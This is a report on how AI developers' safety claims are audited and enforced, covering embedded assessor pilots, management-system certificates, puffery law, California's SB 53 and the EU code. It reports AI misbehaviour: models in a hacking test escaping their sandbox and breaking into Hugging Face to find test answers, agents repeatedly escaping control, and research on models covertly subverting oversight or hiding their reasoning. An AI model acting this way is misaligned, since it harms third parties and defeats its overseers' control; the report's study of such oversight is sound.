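OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot looks much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

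| Assessor | Scope | Time and access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (first assessment) | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks, with internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
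| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning | The same right to request redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Under one of the other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and sets its own priorities there. Under the other, Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, which may be useful to OpenAI without giving outsiders an independent opinion.

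Mowshowitz also separates two commitments. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI has plausibly kept that promise, which was vaguer and easier to keep than the one Altman himself made on 12 September. He promised employee-level access, and the pilot doesn't fulfil that.

Apollo's assignment is a good example of splitting. It will assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls:

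1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

One documented attempt would refute the third claim. But the second and third both depend on the fourth, because if a model's reasoning can hide an attempt, the record may show no attempts only because nobody saw them.

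Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. Transluce has a similar right, and will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's findings on internal-only models will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public report could be more favourable than the one the committee reads.

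The first results from Anthropic show that a company's right to redact can make an auditor's work hard to verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted material could speed up other developers and that the committee couldn't have it either. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

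Anthropic made no redactions to an earlier review, although the reviewers worked under worse terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Assessors with deeper access see more that a company wants to keep secret, so readers may end up checking less of the assessment themselves and relying more on the assessor's judgement.

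Payment is a smaller problem in these pilots than it might be. METR took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce takes no money from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and desks. But an assessor can depend on a company without being paid by it. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access.

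It is unclear whether unpaid work can grow to cover the whole industry. Anthropic's criteria for independence bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially. Yet *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published by Anthropic, announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also conceded that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to fund an AAL-3 audit.

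### One review, claim by claim

In May, METR (2026) published a review of only one section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report*. That section argued for the bundled claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development.

| Component claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| The risk is very low | Confirmed, but partly on evidence from outside the report |
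| The report's evidence is enough to show this | Disputed |
| Anthropic's internal survey on model use supports the conclusion | Disputed, because of the small sample, coarse questions and framing |
| The report summarises the survey correctly | Disputed: Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" |
| The argument covers how automated research could lead to harm | Disputed: it overlooked large speed-ups short of full automation |
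| More capable models are also safe; the rest of the *Risk Report* is sound | Left alone |

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. It also cited the lack of public reports of such automation, but this is weaker support because a company might not announce it. It would therefore be accurate to report either that METR agrees the risk is very low or that it finds the report's evidence inadequate.

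Some of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what it drew on from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where private evidence had affected its conclusions, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust. METR kept the original review online beside the updated one, which anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

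The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), also split a claim. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Certificates for management systems

Many companies prefer a certificate to an auditor's opinion. The best-known certificate for AI is for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage its work on AI. The organisation has to define the system's scope, assess the risks and effects of its AI, choose controls and justify the ones it leaves out, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification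 body then checks that these procedures exist and that staff follow them.

The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers. A developer could hold a valid certificate and release a model whose filter blocks only 60% of harmful requests, as long as it had assessed that risk and accepted it under its own procedure. For Model M, a certificate would be fair evidence that the developer has a process for handling reports of harm, but it wouldn't show that the developer answers them within 10 working days, as part 10 requires.

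The general rules for certifying management systems forbid companies to use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product is certified. But a customer who sees "ISO 42001 certified" beside a chatbot's name may still think the chatbot itself is certified. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, 17 months before it launched Fable 5. The certificate covers how the company organises its work, but not whether that model is safe.

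*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for a different kind of certificate, for which independent certifiers would examine deployed systems, including the people and safeguards around them, and look for evidence of benefit as well as harm. The paper uses "responsible" AI to refer to a company's internal process and "trustworthy" AI to refer to results in the world that outsiders can verify.

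Their case, published in July, is mainly economic. Buyers can't tell a careful developer from one that only uses the same words, so they discount both, and the careful one can't charge more for its extra care. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after used cars with hidden faults. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

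Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that more disclosure wouldn't necessarily help, because a company that documents its weaknesses reveals them to rivals and to people who might sue, while a competitor that discloses nothing avoids both risks. A certifier could read the sensitive evidence and publish only the result. This is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but it applies equally well to an audit opinion.

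The hardest problem is measuring the results. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that established evaluation methods can't yet measure what trustworthiness requires. Tests score a model's outputs, but its effects depend on the whole system in use. Even with good measurements, a certifier would have to weigh benefits to some people against harms to others before awarding a single mark, and there is no agreement on how to weigh them.

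Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing and verifying before the science is ready. According to Cotra, companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The first point is a little too strong, since Anthropic numbered its claims in August. But one of those claims is that its training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. An auditor could examine the reasoning for that claim, but no observation would show whether "somewhat unlikely" was the right estimate.

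### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of real results since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. Employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

An audit under Local Law 144 doesn't establish that a tool is fair. It only compares how often the tool selects candidates from different groups. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the share of candidates selected by the share for the most-selected group. The result is the *impact ratio*. A tool that selects men at twice the rate of women has a ratio of 0.5 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a 0.5 has met the audit requirement,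 though it may still face a discrimination suit. The audit also doesn't cover age, disability, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

The larger weakness was coverage. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that a search of 391 employers with 155 student investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. The researchers therefore couldn't conclude that an employer with no notice had broken the law, because it might use no such tool or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition.

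Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse figures had a strong incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to them. The published audits therefore can't show how fair hiring tools are in general.

The state comptroller reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department acted mainly on complaints, and had received two in two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

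If every employer had published a short statement saying whether it used an automated hiring tool and why it thought the law did or didn't apply, the students and the department would have had claims they could try to refute.

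## How regulators and courts treat broad safety claims

US law often excuses vague praise but punishes specific false statements, so a company can lower its legal risk by staying vague. A developer that replaces "Model M is safe to release" with twelve checkable claims gives its critics twelve statements to challenge in court. Rules on environmental advertising instead push companies to be specific, and California and the European Union (EU) now hold the largest AI developers to some of their own detailed promises.

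### Puffery and substantiation

Lawyers use *puffery* to mean praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would take it as fact. US judges usually dismiss legal claims based on puffery before the plaintiff can demand the company's internal documents.

Factual statements carry more risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, a requirement known as *substantiation*. How much evidence they need depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do and on what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that makes a claim without evidence can break the rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

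The FTC has applied the rule to AI products. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. A few months earlier it accused IntelliVision of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the accusations. The FTC would have had a much harder case against Workado if the company had called its detector "highly reliable" instead of giving a figure.

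The puffery defence can extend even to safety claims about infant car seats. One manufacturer advertised a "higher standard of safety", then recalled its seats because a pin in the harness tended to break. In April 2026, a federal judge in New York agreed that a seat which parents had to inspect before every use was defective, but dismissed the advertising claims as too vague (Tushnet, 2026, *"higher standard of safety" is puffery even as to child car seats*).

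The judge also distinguished between claiming to sell the safest product and claiming to set the highest safety standards, because standards describe a plan, not an outcome. Some courts thought Uber's similar phrase "the safest rides on the road" was a verifiable comparison, while others dismissed such statements as boasting. Tushnet is sarcastic about expecting consumers to read like lawyers.

The distinction would help AI developers, since their safety frameworks mostly describe standards and plans. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's claim that Astra was "significantly safer" than its predecessor carried more legal risk than praise for its own high standards would have.

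### What courts have done with claims about AI

Most AI cases so far have been about what a product could do, not whether it was safe. Many come from investors who say a company misled them. Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) counts seven such suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2025), examined nine rulings in AI-related cases up to June 2025 and found that the court dismissed all or part of the case each time. The companies didn't necessarily win all nine, because a judge who dismisses part of a case may be separating the vague statements from the specific ones.

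| Statement | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Tesla's self-driving technology is "superhuman" | Too vague to sue over |
| The AI of Upstart, a lending company, is "magical" | Too vague to sue over |
| Upstart's AI can approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems | Verifiable, so the claim could go ahead |
| Anthropic's most expensive Claude plans give "5x" and "20x" usage | Plausibly misleading, so the case could go ahead |

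The Tesla ruling also excused forward-looking statements such as projected launch dates, according to the Daily Journal. The Upstart case is the clearest example of the asymmetry, because one judge treated parts of the same company's publicity differently (Mealey's, 2023).

In the Anthropic case, a customer complained that plans costing $100 and $200 a month gave far less usage than advertised, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a magistrate judge removed parts of the case but let the rest proceed. This ruling and the one on Upstart decided only that a court could determine whether the statements were false, not that any of them were.

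The law firm Akerman advises companies to use the puffery argument but warns that it won't protect vague praise paired with specific figures, or praise published around the same time as data that suggested the opposite. The second limit matters for AI developers because they test their models heavily before launch. A company that announced "strong safeguards" a week after its own testers had easily broken them might not be able to defend the phrase as puffery.

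A Delaware Chancery Court judge has also refused to treat all exaggeration about AI as puffery. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), a company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by presenting its AI as a working product when it isn't one.

In another lawsuit over car seats, a federal judge in California dismissed the claim that the maker had misrepresented its products' safety but allowed claims about what it had left out, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses False Advertising Claims In Car Seat Suit, Allows Omission Claims* (2026). An AI developer whose praise for its product is too vague to be false could still have to answer for a known danger it didn't mention.

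Several US states are asking courts to decide whether calling an AI product "safe" can itself be misleading. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and offered instructions to children considering suicide. Eight more states announced suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated and share lawyers but filed separately, so courts could rule differently on the same words. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

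### The opposite rule for "eco-friendly"

Environmental advertising once had the same problem, since "green" can describe a product's materials, manufacture, packaging or disposal. In its *Green Guides*, last revised in 2012, the FTC tells companies not to make unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly" because it considers them highly unlikely to be able to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. Such claims are hard to interpret, and consumers may take them to mean that a product has no environmental drawbacks. Companies may call a product "eco-friendly" if they clearly and prominently state which benefit they mean and the rest of the advertisement doesn't imply more.

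A court may excuse "higher standard of safety" as puffery because it could mean many things, while the FTC objects to "eco-friendly" for the same reason.

The guides aren't binding, and the FTC still has to prove deception in each case. California goes further by requiring any company that advertises a consumer product there as "environmentally safe", or uses similar terms, to keep written evidence for the claim and give it to any member of the public who asks. The evidence must cover the company's reasons for the claim and any significant harm the product does to the environment. The public has no equivalent right to see the evidence behind a claim that an AI model is "safe for general use".

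The EU's rules are stricter. Its general law on unfair commercial practices tolerates exaggeration that nobody would take literally, but a directive from 2024 adds specific bans for environmental claims, which member states had to apply from 27 September 2026. Four of its provisions have obvious counterparts in AI:

| What EU law restricts | A comparable AI claim |
|---|---|
| A generic environmental claim, unless the company can show recognised excellent performance | "Our model is safe" |
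| A claim about a whole product or business that is true of only one aspect | "Our model is safe", when the evidence covers only its public app |
| A sustainability label with no certification scheme or public authority behind it | A "responsible AI" badge that the company designed itself |
| A claim about future performance without a detailed public plan, measurable targets with dates, and regular checks by an independent expert | "We will develop AI responsibly" |

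The directive gives "climate friendly packaging" as an example of a generic claim, and a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging comes from renewable sources as an example of a specific one. For Model M, the specific version would be something like part 8, on the filter's block rate.

These rules would be hard to copy for AI. A company can prove excellent environmental performance through an official scheme such as the EU Ecolabel, which has published criteria for each type of product. AI has no comparable scheme for safety, so the same rule would in practice ban the word "safe" from advertisements. That might be an improvement, but customers still wouldn't know which models are dangerous. A company could also follow the rule by advertising only the specific results that make it look good.

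### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It requires each of these large developers to publish and follow its own safety rules, but it doesn't define how safe a model must be.

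| Duty | What the law requires | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | A description of how the company handles ten subjects, including danger thresholds, security of unreleased weights and risks from using its own models internally | Whether it is on the company's website and covers all ten |
| Follow it | The company must "implement" and "comply with" what it published | Only the promises that leave a public trace |
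| Report on each new model | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved | Whether the report contains what the framework leads readers to expect |
| Avoid misleading people | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether it follows its framework | Contradictions between the statement and other evidence |
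| Report critical incidents | A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and a warning to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Very little, because the reports aren't public |

SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore mostly doesn't cover self-harm, fairness or the privacy of training data, even when they are a large part of a claim that a model is safe.

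A developer that breaks any of the five duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

The law can turn a company's wording into duties. Suppose the developer of Model M had written in its framework: "Before release, we test every model for weapons knowledge, and an outside tester confirms the result." The developer would then have at least four duties, which are to run the test, run it on every model, finish before release, and get an outside tester to confirm the result. If it skips the confirmation, it may break the law, and it may break the law again if it then announces that it followed its framework.

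If the company had instead written "We take appropriate steps to assess our models," it would be very difficult to show that it had broken that promise. SB 53 preserves some of the incentive to be vague, because companies write the promises that the state will enforce. The law requires them to cover ten subjects, but that requirement doesn't limit how vaguely they can write about each one.

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule doesn't prevent a company from weakening its commitments, but it gives commitment trackers a date and a reason that they would otherwise have to reconstruct.

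The good-faith exception covers a statement that the company "made in good faith" and that was reasonable under the circumstances. It doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own policy might have a defence for saying that it had complied, but not for failing to comply.

### One condition or two: GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 was about the meaning of one such promise. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that also grades companies' frameworks, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the misalignment safeguards that this rating required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research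 or hiding its abilities.

In OpenAI's view the rating alone was not enough. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports the company's position that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The two readings differ in only one situation:

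| Reading of the framework | High capability and long-range autonomy | High capability only |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project: one condition | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI: two conditions | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex was in the right-hand column. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

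Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence still requires the model to lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded that it does, based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI's decision to treat autonomy as absent also differs from its approach to ChatGPT agent in 2025, when it treated an uncertain capability as present.

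OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by tying the trigger to a named test. It could have written, "These safeguards apply to any model that reaches High in cybersecurity and completes more than half of the tasks in a named autonomy test."

The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

### Missing risk tiers: GPT-5.6 and Astra

The second allegation is easier for outsiders to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

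OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards assigned a tier in any category. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish assessments, as the foundation of its approach, and said that the newer governance framework "explain[s] how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, the governance framework is closer to a guide for regulators than a second set of tests. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the older tests can't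 cover all four categories.

OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers but didn't publish them. SB 53 makes that defence difficult, because the report on each new model has to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments that the company carried out under its framework. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary of any assessments it did, and if it did none, it may not have followed its framework. This argument isn't conclusive, because a summary need not mention a tier, the law lets companies redact some material, and harmful manipulation is not among the three kinds of catastrophic risk that SB 53 defines.

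The maximum penalty also depends on how the state divides the promise into violations. It would be $3 million if each of the three model releases counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does. SB 53 doesn't settle which count is right.

Neither allegation has led to any known official finding. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor: companies choose their own plan, then must follow it and be honest about it. Both disputes suggest that even this is hard to enforce when a company has several overlapping policies and interprets them itself.

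### California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that the site might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

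SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident. Two of them, loss of control and tampering with or theft of a model's weights, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third, harm from a catastrophic risk, has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems, but nobody was hurt.

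The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That description seems slightly too broad, because the exclusion is for evaluations designed to elicit this deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. But the state would still have had to show that the model deceived OpenAI and that the catastrophic risk was materially higher.

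In August, OpenAI asked California to extend a law that the company had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. The head of one AI company said this might both protect the public and burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

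California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including statements likely to deceive the public. The public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers a whole community.

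The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about three matters:

| What OpenAI told the public, by the state's account | What the state alleges was true |
|---|---|
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections when training and testing experimental models |
| It monitored its models robustly | It missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it |
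| Its test environments were secure enough to prevent real damage | The environment was flawed, and OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that it couldn't contain the models |

The first row may be the weakest on its own, because testers often have to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, as the outside tester does in part 5 of the Model M example. Whether OpenAI misled anyone depends on what it had said about such tests and about the protections that replaced the filters. The second and third rows include dated events that a court can investigate.

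OpenAI could argue that words such as "robust" and "secure" are puffery. But the state also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, which may be more specific than its publicity, and the nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. The state can also investigate further than most plaintiffs. It says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

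*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct in question. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

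Four advocacy groups filed a broader case the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, and cites incidents including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Because the groups are private plaintiffs, the Unfair Competition Law requires them to show that they lost money or property themselves, which the attorney general doesn't have to do.

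### The FTC's inquiry

The federal government is asking similar questions but has not yet accused any company. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI.

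In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) cites a person familiar with the demands who said that the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could then compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time, the comparison that substantiation requires. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other organisations later. As of mid-October, it was still gathering evidence.

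The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement, even if the agency wins its case. It can get an order that forbids further deception, and seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

A White House task force that the FTC's chair helps lead announced that all AI companies must notify the government of incidents immediately and remedy them. As announced, this goes further than SB 53, but Curi doesn't say what would count as an incident or what would happen to a company that fails to report one.

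### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes general duties on companies that provide the most capable models, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, splits these duties into smaller ones. Its chapter on safety and security has ten commitments, each divided into measures. For example, the commitment on deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires a company to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

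The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, the same four that appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. This supports OpenAI's description of the framework as a response to regulators. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow whatever their frameworks contain, a promise shaped by European requirements may also have become enforceable in California.

| | SB 53 | The EU code's safety chapter |
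|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who writes the promises | Each company, on ten set subjects | A common text, which each company applies in its own framework |
| Who sees the evidence | The public sees the framework and summaries; the state gets incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The EU's AI Office gets the framework and a report on each model; the public gets summaries where they are needed to deal with the risks |
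| First incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model within five days, even if nobody is injured. This comes closer than SB 53 to covering an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, but one of the models involved was unreleased, and the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market.

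Signing the code is voluntary. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

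The AI Office has stronger powers to demand evidence than SB 53 gives anyone. It can require documents, seek access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that refuses to provide information or access can be fined even if the model turns out to be safe.

The first known use of these powers was the August round of formal requests for information. Customers and researchers can't make such requests. They may learn that a company signed the code but never see the full reports that would show whether the company followed it.
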